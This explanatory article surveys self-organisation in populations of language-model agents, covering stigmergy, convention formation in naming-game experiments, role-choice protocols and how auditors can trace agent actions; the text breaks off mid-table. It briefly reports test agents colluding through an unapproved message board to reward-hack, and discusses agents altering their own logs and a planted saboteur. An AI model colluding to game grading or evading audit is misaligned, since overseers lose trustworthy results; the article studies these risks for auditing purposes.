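# Design and auditability of self-organising multi-agent AI systems

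## Self-organisation, information flow and audit in populations of AI agents

A self-organising multi-agent AI system is a population of AI agents that develops lasting order nobody assigned, such as a division of labour or a chain of command. An agent is a language model that receives a goal and then works in a loop, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, reading the results and choosing its next step. A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions or messages affect one another. Its designers usually supply a coordination protocol, which determines which agents act when and which messages or results each one sees. The protocol can be strict, as when the second agent starts only after the first has finished, or loose, as when all the agents have access to a shared folder.

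Computer scientists built multi-agent systems for decades before language models existed. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică et al., 2025) compares those older systems with agents built on language models. Programmers gave the older agents explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The newer ones rely on what they learned in training and communicate in ordinary prose, which is more flexible but also more ambiguous. The subject became urgent in July 2026, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's test agents helped one another cheat by using a message board that the company had not approved, according to Greenblatt (2026) of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Such cheating, called reward hacking, means getting a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task.

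### Coordination through traces

Ants show how order can arise without central control. *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* describes how the Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, builds trails between the several nests of a colony. Each ant drops a pheromone, a chemical that attracts other ants, at regular intervals as it explores. The first network is a tangle with many redundant paths. The pheromone evaporates, and because long routes take longer to walk, they get fewer passes and fade. Short routes get more traffic and so more pheromone, which attracts still more ants. The colony ends up with an efficient network, although no ant planned it or knows its full layout.

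The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé, who worked on termites, named this kind of coordination stigmergy in 1959, from the Greek words for "mark" and "work". According to Theraulaz and Bonabeau in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, the concept explained how insects in a colony can each work as if alone, yet produce joint work that looks coordinated. The insects coordinate through traces in the environment instead of direct messages. For AI agents, the trace may be a file in a shared folder, a comment in code or a score on a leaderboard.

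Self-organisation is lasting order that arises from agents' interactions and that nobody assigned from outside. Reorganisation is a change in that order after a shock, a new discovery, or the arrival or loss of members, as when ants find another route after a stone falls across their trail. An ant trail's pheromone evaporates, which clears stale information, but a file stays until somebody deletes it. An agent that joins on the fifth day may therefore follow a note that was already wrong on the second.

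### Ashby's argument and the engineers' reply

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), brought the term "self-organizing system" into use in 1947. Ashby (1962) argued in *Principles of the self-organizing system* that, strictly speaking, no system organises itself. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains the argument in the notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. A system's organisation is the rule that takes its present state to its next state, and a self-organising system would at least have to change that rule.

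If a machine does one thing while cold and another once hot, its behaviour changes with its state, but its rule stays the same because the rule covers both cases. If an outside input changes the rule, the system has not changed the rule itself. Counting the source of that input as part of the system gives a larger system with a single constant rule, so the larger system has not changed its own rule either.

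*More on self-organisation varieties* (Berrisford, 2017) quotes Ashby as calling the joining of separate parts "perfectly straightforward". Ashby objected to the idea that a machine can move by itself from a bad way of behaving to a good one. He held that a machine S can only appear to do this when another machine x acts on it. The homeostat, his model of an adaptive organism, has such an x built in. Its lower level keeps a few essential variables within a safe range. When they stray, an upper level resets the lower level's connections at random, and the machine survives if the new connections happen to work.

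Shalizi rightly objects that this is not what most people mean by self-organisation, but the argument is still a useful check on reasoning. In a population of language-model agents, S is the pattern of roles and habits, and x is everything that acts on it: the trained model, the prompts, the tools, the protocol and the shared files. The pattern can shift in ways that nobody foresaw while x stays as the designers left it. An order that nobody assigned may therefore still result from someone's choices.

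Whether a system counts as self-organising also depends on what the observer measures. Gershenson and Heylighen's *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* gives an example with four possible states, a1, a2, b1 and b2. It measures disorder by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each state; H is highest when all states are equally likely. The probabilities start at 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 and end at 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. Entropy over the four states rises from about 1.72 to 1.97, so the system becomes more disordered. But an observer who groups the two a-states together, and likewise the two b-states, sees the probabilities change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.6. For that observer, entropy falls from 1 to about 0.97, and the system has organised itself. The same problem arises with AI agents, whose job titles may become stable while the work each agent does becomes more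 mixed. A claim that they "formed a hierarchy" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is based on their titles or their work.

Engineers mostly avoid the difficulty of defining self-organisation. In *A General Methodology for Designing Self-Organizing Systems*, Gershenson requires only that elements interact to achieve a global function dynamically, with no single element imposing it. A designer can't feasibly tell each element of a complex system what to do, but can use what Gershenson calls mediators to constrain how the elements affect one another. Traffic lights, for example, reduce conflicts over road space without changing drivers' destinations.

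Gershenson also offers a way to measure whether a mediator is needed. Each agent i has a satisfaction σᵢ between 0 and 1, for how far it has reached its goals, and the whole system has a satisfaction σ_sys. If there are n agents, the friction that agent i causes is

φᵢ = [−Δσᵢ − (n − 1)Δσ_sys] / n,

where Δ stands for a change. Say one agent in ten hogs a shared processor, raises its own satisfaction by 0.2 and lowers the system's by 0.1. Its friction is (−0.2 + 0.9)/10 = 0.07. A good mediator, perhaps a time limit on the processor, would bring that down to zero or below, where one agent's gain also helps the rest. Gershenson concedes that in a large and changing system nobody knows precisely how individual satisfactions combine into the system's, so predictions remain incomplete. A later review, Gershenson (2024), in *Self-Organizing Systems*, gives a case from practice. In 2016 Gershenson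 and colleagues improved the flow of passengers in the Mexico City metro by changing how they got on and off the trains. They could not change the passengers.

Organic computing, a research programme that began in Germany in 2002, took the same idea into computer engineering. Its motto was to move design-time decisions into runtime. The user sets goals, and the system changes its own structure to meet them as conditions change. Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017), in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, call this "controlled self-organisation" and admit that the phrase is somewhat contradictory. A unit called an observer/controller monitors the productive part of the system and adjusts it. People keep ultimate control, and the system must be able to account for its decisions on request. According to Tomforde and colleagues, such systems return to acceptable performance sooner after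 a disturbance than conventional ones do, but are not inherently faster or better.

This answers Ashby well enough, since the designers control x and leave S open. It is less clear how reassuring this is for language models. The observer/controller scheme requires someone to know which variables to watch, and this is often uncertain when agents coordinate in free prose.

### Four properties of an agent society

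A group of agents can organise itself without being something we would call a society. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) proposes four properties that a society of agents needs and, for each, describes a system that falls short.

The first listed requirement is individualised objectives. Each agent must pursue its own interests, or its user's, even when these conflict with those of other agents or the platform. The objectives need not differ between agents, so traders who all want profit qualify. The next requirement is rules and governance, meaning shared constraints on what agents may do and see, a way to settle disputes, and consequences for violations. Agents that interact ad hoc on the open internet have objectives but lack this structure. Governance in this sense requires institutions, meaning enforced rules about roles, resources, review or reputation,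 so a prompt instructing agents to be honest does not count.

Autonomy means that the agents are the main decision-makers, though a person may set the goal. Conventional trading algorithms don't meet this criterion because they execute a strategy that a firm wrote in advance, so any society they form is a society of firms. The last property, scale and complexity, requires a large population with sustained interactions that change over time. Two or three agents negotiating a price are too few. Commercial chatbots have the scale, since they serve billions of people, but they lack the complexity because they form no lasting relations with one another.

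Ordinary agent teams most clearly lack individualised objectives. In a typical coding team, one agent plans, one writes and one reviews, all for a single task, which is why Lee and colleagues treat the whole team as one actor. Most such teams also lack scale. They do have rules, set by a protocol, and some autonomy in how they carry out their parts, though a tight protocol can leave very little. Bădică and colleagues report a similar doubt among researchers on the older systems, who suspect that many products sold as "multi-agent" have neither real autonomy nor much social interaction.

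Lee and colleagues say that no existing system fully has all four properties. They don't specify how large a population must be, and they accept that their list may be incomplete. The list is useful for judging how far a finding might generalise. For example, a convention that forms among identical agents with one shared goal is self-organisation, but it is weak evidence about agents that work for rival owners.

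### How fast and how faithfully information moves

Two small formulas help with judging how quickly a discovery, a habit or a mistake could pass through a population. The first is the logistic equation,

dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K),

where N is the number of agents that have picked up the idea, K is the number that could, and b is the rate at which each holder passes it on while almost nobody else has it. Early on N/K is close to zero, so growth is nearly exponential and N doubles every ln 2 / b. Later most contacts are with agents that already have the idea, and growth slows to nothing.

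If one of 1,000 agents starts with the idea and b = 0.5 per hour, the number of agents with the idea doubles about every 1.4 hours at first. An operator who checks after nine hours finds about 80 agents with the idea, and after eighteen hours about 890. Half the agents have it after 13.8 hours. With 10,000 agents, reaching half takes 18.4 hours, so a population ten times larger gives the operator less than five hours of extra warning.

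The equation assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet every other, but a protocol may make some meetings more likely than others. On a shared board, a single post can reach all its readers at once, so adoption no longer starts slowly. Agents built on the same model may also discover the same trick independently, and the resulting curve can look just like contagion. The value of b changes if agents herd. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that language-model agents revise their choices when their own confidence is low and their peers seem sure, so the tenth agent to adopt an idea may influence others more than the first did. The equation also has no term for agents that drop out of N because they restart with an empty memory.

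The second formula gives fidelity, the share of a message's content that survives as it passes from agent to agent. If a share f survives each hop, f^h survives after h hops. After ten hops, about 60% of the content is left at 95% fidelity per hop, about 90% at 99%, and 35% at 90%. The number of hops depends on the protocol. If each agent briefs ten others at 95% fidelity, a message reaches the last thousand agents in three hops with 86% of its content. If all of them read the original on a board, it reaches them in one hop with 95%.

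This formula, too, leaves things out. It treats all content as equally important, but the 5% that drops out may be the word "untested". It also ignores what agents add along the way and how they can repair losses. Claude Shannon showed in 1948, as Gershenson recounts, that one can send information reliably over an unreliable channel, and agents can do this with little effort, such as by repeating a message by several routes or going back to the source. Most importantly, high fidelity doesn't make a message true. If each agent copies a file perfectly (f = 1), a wrong number in it will still be there after ten hops. Measures that raise fidelity will therefore help false results spread as well as true ones, unless somebody along the way checks the content.

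### Four questions for an auditor

Auditability is how well an outsider can establish what a system did, which agents did it and why. The basic record is the transcript, a log of one agent's run that contains its actions, their results and sometimes its written reasoning.

Stigmergy, where agents coordinate through changes to a shared environment, makes it harder to keep complete records. A log of every direct message will miss coordination through a shared file unless each change to the file is also recorded. Missing entries are also difficult to notice, though numbering the entries consecutively helps reveal them.

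An agent that can write to its own log can also alter earlier entries. The usual defence is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that is computed from a record and changes if the record does. If each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before, and somebody keeps the latest fingerprint out of the agents' reach, an auditor can detect later changes. The method can't detect an entry that was false when the agent wrote it.

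It can be hard to attribute an act to a particular agent. Several agents may share an account, and a digital signature shows which key signed a message but not who decided to send it. A person may also have influenced what the agent did. Lee and colleagues note that public posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, do not alone reveal how far an agent acted on its own decisions and how far a user prompted it.

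Bădică and colleagues contrast language models with the expert systems of the 1980s, whose developers could trace a conclusion through explicit if-then rules. They call expert systems a glass box and language models a black box. A transcript with written reasoning helps somewhat, but the model also generates that reasoning, which need not match whatever produced the act. Nobody can read ten thousand transcripts closely, so auditors turn to automated detectors. The usefulness of a detector depends heavily on its false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases that it flags. Suppose 20 runs out of 10,020 involved cheating, and a detector catches all 20 with a false-positive rate of 1%. It also flags 100 of the 10,000 innocent runs, so 100 of the 120 flagged runs are innocent.

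## How a population of agents settles on a convention and abandons it

A convention is a shared habit that could just as well have been different, such as greeting people with a handshake. It is one of the simplest kinds of self-organisation, and researchers can study it step by step in a small game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of language-model agents play a naming game. The groups agreed on a name without a leader. They favoured some names even where single agents showed no preference, and they dropped an agreed name when enough stubborn agents kept using another.

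### The naming game

In the main experiment, each group had 24 agents, all running on the same model. At each step the program picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see its last five interactions, including both players' choices and its own score. Nothing rewarded agreement across the whole group. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention that partners kept changing or that a larger group existed.

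If the partner picks a certain letter with probability p, choosing that letter earns 100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50 points on average. At the start, p is about 1/10 for every letter, so any choice loses 35 points on average. The best choice is the letter the partner is most likely to pick, which an agent can judge only from what its earlier partners did.

The prompt encouraged the agents to think step by step, but they had to give their answer before their reason, and the researchers capped the output at six tokens (words or pieces of words). The agents therefore had little chance to deliberate before choosing.

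### Three rounds by hand

In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how often Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct picks each letter after each short history. Their figures are enough to trace a small example with four agents, A, B, C and D.

In the first round the agents have no memory, and the model picks M 50.8% of the time, close to chance. Suppose A picks Q and B picks M, so both lose 50 points, while C and D both pick M and gain 100.

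In the second round A meets C, and B meets D. After a failure the model nearly always switches to its partner's letter, and after a success it nearly always repeats its own letter. So A switches to M (95.1% likely) and C stays with M (99.0%), and they probably match. But B switches to Q (99.5%) while D stays with M (99.0%), so they probably fail to match.

By the third round, A and C are almost certain to pick M. B has failed once with each letter and has an 84.8% probability of going back to M. D has just failed with M and has an 84.1% probability of switching to Q. On average, three of the four agents pick M in this round. In a larger group, too, agents tend to keep their letter after a success and switch to their partner's after a failure, so a letter that gets ahead tends to become even more common.

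With 24 agents and ten letters, groups running on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Claude-3.5-Sonnet had a shared convention by population round 15. The older Llama-2-70b-Chat took longer. Later work by the same researchers defines a population round as as many pairwise interactions as there are agents. If that definition applies here, 15 rounds is 360 interactions, or about 30 per agent. Groups of 200 also reached consensus in a similar number of population rounds, so a larger population gave an observer little extra time to notice a convention forming.

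### A preference that single agents don't show

Groups playing the two-letter game favoured M, although the letters are equally good and each should win about half the time. All 40 groups on Llama-3 and all 40 on Llama-3.1 settled on M, as did 36 of 40 on Llama-2 and 26 of 40 on Claude. But when single agents chose with an empty memory, the researchers' test found no significant preference for either letter in any of the four models. They call the group's preference a collective bias.

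Agent B played M and then Q, failed to match both times, and went back to M on its third move with a probability of 84.8%. An agent that fails with Q and then M goes back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Agents that keep failing therefore drift towards M, which then produces more matches, and each match makes agents less likely to leave M.

A small individual preference that the test missed would not easily explain the Llama-3 result, even though a slight preference is enough to carry the whole group in the standard mathematical model of the game. Single Llama-3 agents picked M slightly less than half the time (2,435 times in 5,000), and all 40 groups still settled on it. Claude's groups split 26 to 14. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so this pair of letters alone doesn't establish a collective bias for Claude.

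In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended their team's earlier finding from letters to more meaningful words, testing eleven word pairs on four models. Interaction sometimes amplified or reversed a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created a new one. Given "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", although single agents had nearly the same initial leanings across all four models.

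To study large populations cheaply, Flint and colleagues recorded each model's choice probabilities for every possible memory and then simulated agents that drew from them. With two words, an interaction has four possible outcomes, so a full memory of five interactions can take 4⁵ = 1,024 forms. For a very large population they describe the dynamics as

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j),

where x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents leaving memory k and the second counts those arriving.

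The equation has no random terms, so the starting mix determines the outcome. In small groups, a few chance early matches can still decide which convention wins, but in larger groups these chance effects average out. With GPT-4o and the word pair "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 62.6% to 100% as the groups grew. The group size above which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

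*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that such a result may no longer be a norm in the usual sense, since a norm could have turned out differently. The result also fits Ashby's argument about self-organisation, because whoever chose the model had in effect determined which word the agents would adopt, even though nobody assigned it.

### What a test of single agents misses

An auditor who tested each agent alone, with an empty memory, would find no preference for M. Testing agents after one interaction would be worse, because Llama-3.1 then picks M only 48.7% of the time, averaged over the possible histories, which suggests the wrong winner. Testing a very small group can also mislead, because single Llama agents prefer "straight" to "gay" and this preference reverses only in groups of six or more.

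Transcripts would help little here. Each would contain a series of matches and mismatches with what looks like one partner, and no agent could explain a group preference it could not observe.

The single model does contain this information, as the simulations by Flint and colleagues show. An auditor can recover it by testing the model on all 1,024 memories and then simulating the meetings. This is practical for a game with two words, but agents that write free prose and remember thousands of messages have far too many possible histories to test, so the auditor has to run the actual group. Lee and colleagues also suggest group-level audits.

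### How a minority overturns a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a convention holds by starting groups in full agreement on one letter, with only that letter in every agent's memory. They then added agents that always played the other letter. The table gives the smallest number of these committed agents that flipped the group.

| Model | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
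| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

A committed minority can overturn a convention by making interactions fail for the agents that follow it. With five committed agents among 24, an ordinary agent meets one in about 22% of its interactions. If it remembers its last five interactions, it has a roughly 30% chance of remembering at least two failures, even before any other ordinary agent has switched. As some agents switch, failures become more common for those still following the convention.

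The favoured letter was harder to replace in every model except Claude, whose groups also had the weakest preference. Llama-3.1 groups gave up Q without any committed agents. Pushing a population towards a name it already leans towards may therefore take very few committed agents, or none.

The figures are not strictly comparable across models. The Llama-3 groups were twice as large, their agents remembered only three interactions, and each condition had three runs instead of ten. For the other models, only flips within 30 population rounds counted, so a smaller minority might succeed given more time. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. Claude's threshold is close to this, but thresholds vary too much between models to give a general figure for AI agents.

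### Did the agents recognise the game?

The naming game is well known in social science, and descriptions of it are probably in the models' training data. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) gave the game's instructions to 14 models and asked what the instructions resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Fewer predicted that the choices would converge. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the agents may simply be reproducing published results. They also object that the simulation's code has agents discard other names after a match, which makes further matches on the same name trivial.

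The researchers answered both points in Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They say that discarding names is a standard part of the game, and that the open question is how pairs that first agreed on different names end up with the same one. They also asked models whether the game involved one other player or a population, and every answer was one player. If agents had kept the first name that succeeded, as the models recommended, different pairs would have stuck to different names and the group would never have agreed.

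Their further argument, that a committed minority could not overturn a memorised result, is only partly convincing. It rules out agents that replay a fixed outcome. But agents could have learned from a textbook to copy their partners after repeated failures, and such agents would also give way to a minority. The collective bias is better evidence, because knowing the game gives an agent no reason to prefer M. Knowing the game also does not explain why Llama-3.1 groups abandon a working convention. Training may well supply the local rule, but the group-level result still depends on how the agents interact. The source of the rule matters less to an operator, since deployed agents bring their training with them.

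### The PIMMUR criticisms

The dispute is part of a wider one about simulated societies. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 simulations from 350 papers against six requirements. Agents should have varied profiles, really interact, and keep a memory. The prompt should not dictate the result (minimal control), the agents should not recognise the experiment (unawareness), and claims about people should be checked against human data (realism). About 91% of the simulations failed at least one requirement. Current models identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases and judged that 50.6% of the prompts steered the agents. The second figure is rough, since the models agreed only moderately with human judges.

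Reruns of five published experiments show how much the prompt can affect the results. In one, about the spread of fake news, the original prompt told agents to display confirmation bias. Without that line, the share of agents who ended up believing the news fell from 56% to 33%. In another, agents passed a message down a chain and were told to be as accurate as possible. The message decayed faster without that instruction. The fifth experiment's result, that a few agents in a growing network collect most of the friends, held after the redesign.

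The naming game does well on some of these requirements. Its agents interact and remember, and nothing in the prompt favours a particular letter, although the payoffs reward matching. It fails on profiles, because the agents are identical copies, and on unawareness, as Barrie and Törnberg showed. Realism matters only for the comparison with human tipping points. *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies of machine populations in their own right, and Flint Ashery and colleagues say they don't use their agents as stand-ins for people. The criticisms therefore weaken inferences from the agents to human society much more than they weaken the findings about the agents themselves.

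### Newer models and mixed populations

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, retested the basic result by running twelve open-weight models through five social experiments, including a naming game with 24 agents, ten names and a five-interaction memory. Convention formation was the only finding that Bin Tareaf rated as robust, but in one model, presenting the agents' personas as a table instead of a sentence stopped conventions from forming.

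At first the agents seemed to agree without negotiating, because they all saw the names in the same order and shared a preference for certain names. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times longer in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. The original study avoided this problem by reshuffling the list for every agent at every interaction. In a working system, a designer who gives all agents the list in the same order may unintentionally choose their convention.

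The outcome also depends on which agents can meet. In the original game, any two agents could meet. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) gives each of 16 agents three fixed neighbours and finds that groups can fragment as well as agree. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reports that the pattern of links also affects a population's vulnerability. Neither set-up is much like the open message board that OpenAI's test agents used, where one post can reach everyone.

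Real populations may also mix models. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) tested mixed groups across seven model families and found that the stronger model's convention takes over. It attributes this to language models' tendency to repeat whatever is most common in their memory, which is stronger in larger models. An operator who upgrades some agents may therefore change the conventions of the rest, even if none of the upgraded agents is committed to a particular convention.

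## Fixed roles against self-chosen roles in 25,000 tasks

Agents in the naming game are rewarded for making the same choice, but a team with a larger job usually needs its members to take different roles, so that the planning and checking get done and nobody repeats work. Designers commonly assign these roles in advance. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) tested whether agents do better when they choose their own roles, in more than 25,000 task runs with eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. Groups scored highest when the designer fixed the order of turns and let the agents choose their roles.

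### One task under four protocols

Suppose a hospital has lost access to its patient records after a cyberattack, and four agents, A to D, must write a response plan. Dochkina's four main protocols differ in what each agent knows when it decides what to do.

Under Coordinator, A reads the task, plans the work and gives B the technical recovery, C the legal duties and D the message to patients. B, C and D follow that plan, so if A overlooks the paper forms that the wards need in the meantime, nobody is assigned to provide them.

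Under Sequential, the agents take turns in a fixed order, and each reads what the earlier ones produced for this task. A chooses the technical recovery. B reads A's steps, notices that they leave out the wards, and takes on the wards. C covers the legal duties. D reads all three contributions and writes the message to patients, or abstains if it has nothing to add. Dochkina compares this to a sports draft, in which each team picks knowing all the previous picks.

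Under Broadcast, the agents announce what they intend to do before they decide. All four may announce the technical recovery, see the overlap, and all switch to the legal duties. An announcement doesn't reliably predict what an agent will do, because the agent can still choose differently after seeing the others' announcements.

Under Shared, the agents consult a common record of earlier tasks. Even when the record is accurate, they can misjudge who will do what, because the current task may differ from the earlier ones. If B usually handled legal questions, the others may leave these to B, while B sees that this attack is mostly a technical problem and does something else, so nobody handles the legal questions.

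Agents can sometimes coordinate well without seeing one another's work. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), copies of one model had to settle conflicts over who should pursue which goal. They exchanged goal rankings once and then decided separately. Across 8,511 conflicts, five of seven models made compatible choices more than 90% of the time in the first round. Those agents had information about the decision they faced, and Shared does not supply such information.

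Sequential is slow, since 256 agents need 256 turns. Dochkina suggests running agents in batches, and batches of 16 would cut this to 16 rounds, though agents in the same batch could again choose the same job. Sequential also passes an early mistake intact to every later agent. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that adding agents did not make results more consistent from run to run, and suggests that later agents tend to accept the framing that earlier ones set.

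Sequential is fairly convenient to audit. The auditor can see from the record which contributions D could read, and can rerun D without C's contribution to see whether D's choice changes. A Coordinator run has one plan to inspect. Auditing Broadcast requires a record of both the announcements and the decisions, and auditing Shared requires a copy of the common record as it stood at each decision.

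### How much the protocol matters

Language models graded the results on criteria such as completeness and actionability, and Dochkina combined the grades into a quality score with a maximum of 1. In a small pilot with one older model, Sequential scored 0.724, Shared scored 0.503, and the other two protocols scored 0.640 and 0.510. In a later test, 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on multi-phase tasks, the third of four difficulty levels. Sequential scored 0.875 and Coordinator scored 0.767.

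The paper's headline 44% gap is Sequential's lead over Shared in the pilot. Few designers would choose Shared, so the 14% lead over Coordinator in the later test is a better measure of what they could gain from Sequential. Dochkina reports a significant lead for Sequential over Coordinator in three models.

The paper also says that protocol explains 44% of the variation in quality among strong models, and choice of model only about 14%. The first figure is the gap between the best and worst protocols on one model, and the second is the gap between Claude and GLM-5, an open-weight model, on one protocol, so neither is a share of variance. Elsewhere the paper puts the spread between models at up to 174%. It therefore gives no good reason to think protocol matters more than choice of model.

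All the tasks were synthetic, and no people graded the results. Dochkina accepts that model judges may have biases, such as a preference for long answers. Groups running on GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.986 and 0.992 on the two easiest levels, so close to the top of the scale that a better protocol could hardly show an advantage. On the hardest level, adversarial tasks, the average fell to 0.614.

Using 256 agents instead of 64 cost 4.6 times as much and made no significant difference to quality (p = 0.61). A buyer would more likely notice that the 192 extra agents produced no detectable improvement than see the result as scaling without loss, as the abstract presents it. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the two sizes are equally good.

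### Thousands of titles

Groups of eight agents came up with 5,006 distinct role names. Dochkina takes this as a sign that agents invent specialised roles, but a language model can easily give the same work different titles. In the hospital example, an "incident communications lead" and a "crisis messaging strategist" would write the same letter to patients. Groups of 64 agents came up with only 5,010 names. This is hard to interpret because more agents choosing roles should produce more names unless they had fewer tasks.

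Gershenson and Heylighen's point about the observer's choice of measure applies here. A better test would be to remove the titles from the agents' contributions and check whether a reader could still tell the roles apart.

Agents also did not keep their roles. Dochkina's index of role stability from task to task fell close to zero, and at 64 agents, 54% of role names appeared only once. If self-organisation means lasting order, these changing roles are closer to improvisation. The turn order lasted, but the designer chose it, which fits Ashby's argument.

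In separate experiments, agents built up skill profiles and received subtasks according to competence. The stability index rose from 0.750 with four agents to 0.906 with 64. This looks much more like specialisation, but the agents did not choose their roles freely.

The claim that agents form shallow hierarchies has a similar weakness. Dochkina measured the longest chain of agents that depended on one another's work. It averaged 1.22 on the easiest tasks and 1.56 on the hardest, and reached 2.0 as groups grew to 64 agents. Dochkina interprets this as at most two layers of management, but an agent that uses another's figures has not necessarily taken orders from it.

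### Abstention and the capability threshold

Agents under Sequential sometimes declined to contribute. In one experiment, 38 of the 60 agents that did not take part had withdrawn by choice (63%, although a figure caption in the paper gives 38%). Under Coordinator, the coordinator excluded all 60. Dochkina associates voluntary withdrawal with higher quality, but the comparison is between Sequential (0.875) and Coordinator (0.767), which also differ in what agents see, so the withdrawals may have contributed nothing to the gap.

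*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that agents reliably recognise when to stand aside. Its teams of four agents had no assigned roles, discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, they scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member. Telling the team who the expert was did not fix this, because the other agents kept seeking a compromise between the expert's view and their own. Larger teams diluted expertise further. These results do not refute Dochkina, because open discussion among equals is a different protocol from Sequential, but they suggest that freedom from assigned roles is not enough by itself.

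Self-chosen roles helped only the stronger models, and below a certain level of capability, agents did better with a rigid structure. Dochkina attributes this to three abilities: judging one's own competence, reasoning through several steps, and following the protocol exactly. The evidence for the first is that Claude abstained 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 only 0.8%. But Dochkina also says that models below the threshold abstain too much and leave parts of the task undone. Because both too little and too much abstention count as signs of weakness, an engineer with a new model would still have to try both arrangements.

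*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* supports the general idea and advises checking that a model is capable enough before building an elaborate structure around it. But the threshold probably also depends on the protocol. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents coordinate through a searchable store of messages, without roles or a coordinator. An agent can publish a finding, search for others' findings, and follow references between them. Each search returns a limited number of messages, ranked partly by how often later work has cited them.

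In this system, even Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, improved its score on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of finding facts scattered across many web documents, from 38.1% with one agent to 65.3% with sixteen. With the same amount of compute, it also outperformed a system in which a coordinator delegates to sub-agents, so a weak model does not always need a coordinator. Qi and colleagues' agents did well while sharing findings about the current task, which also suggests that Shared did badly because of what its common record contained.

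### Recovery after agents leave

Dochkina also disturbed groups of 32 agents by removing a random agent, removing a hub (an agent with many connections), or replacing the model behind a quarter of the agents. Quality recovered within one iteration each time.

The removals were fairly mild tests, because one agent is about 3% of the group and every agent was connected to every other, so a hub was hardly more important than its neighbours. Replacing a quarter of the models is a more serious shock. However, the resilience scores are for three other arrangements, Spectral Hierarchy, Sparse Graph and Mean-Field, so they do not show how Sequential would perform if, say, its first agent failed.

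The paper also says that larger groups recover faster. It supports this with figures that rise from 0.7 to 3.0 as groups grow, but it calls them both "adaptation time" and "adaptation speed" in the same sentence. If they are times, larger groups recovered more slowly.

Qi and colleagues provide stronger evidence on tasks with checkable answers. When one of N agents failed, the group did about as well as N − 1 healthy agents. The failed agent's published messages stayed in the store, so the others lost only its unfinished work, and none of them was waiting for it to act.

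An agent that stays and spreads errors is a harder problem than one that leaves. Pappu and colleagues told one team member to sabotage the work and found little loss of performance, because the team's tendency to compromise limited the saboteur's influence as well as the experts'. But *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) cites earlier work in which hierarchical oversight withstood faulty agents better than flat discussion did.

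### When a team beats one agent

Dochkina's smallest groups had four agents, so the experiment compares teams only with other teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a team is better than a single agent. It tests 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture, giving single agents and teams the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial.

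A centralised team has an orchestrator that divides the task and checks the results. In a decentralised team, every agent debates with every other. Independent agents do not communicate, and the program joins their outputs. Hybrid teams combine an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents. The table gives the success rate of a single agent on five of the six benchmarks and the relative change with two kinds of team.

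| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Workbench | office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| PlanCraft | planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, centralised teams did 19.2% worse than one agent. The average change across all benchmarks and team types was only −0.3% because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

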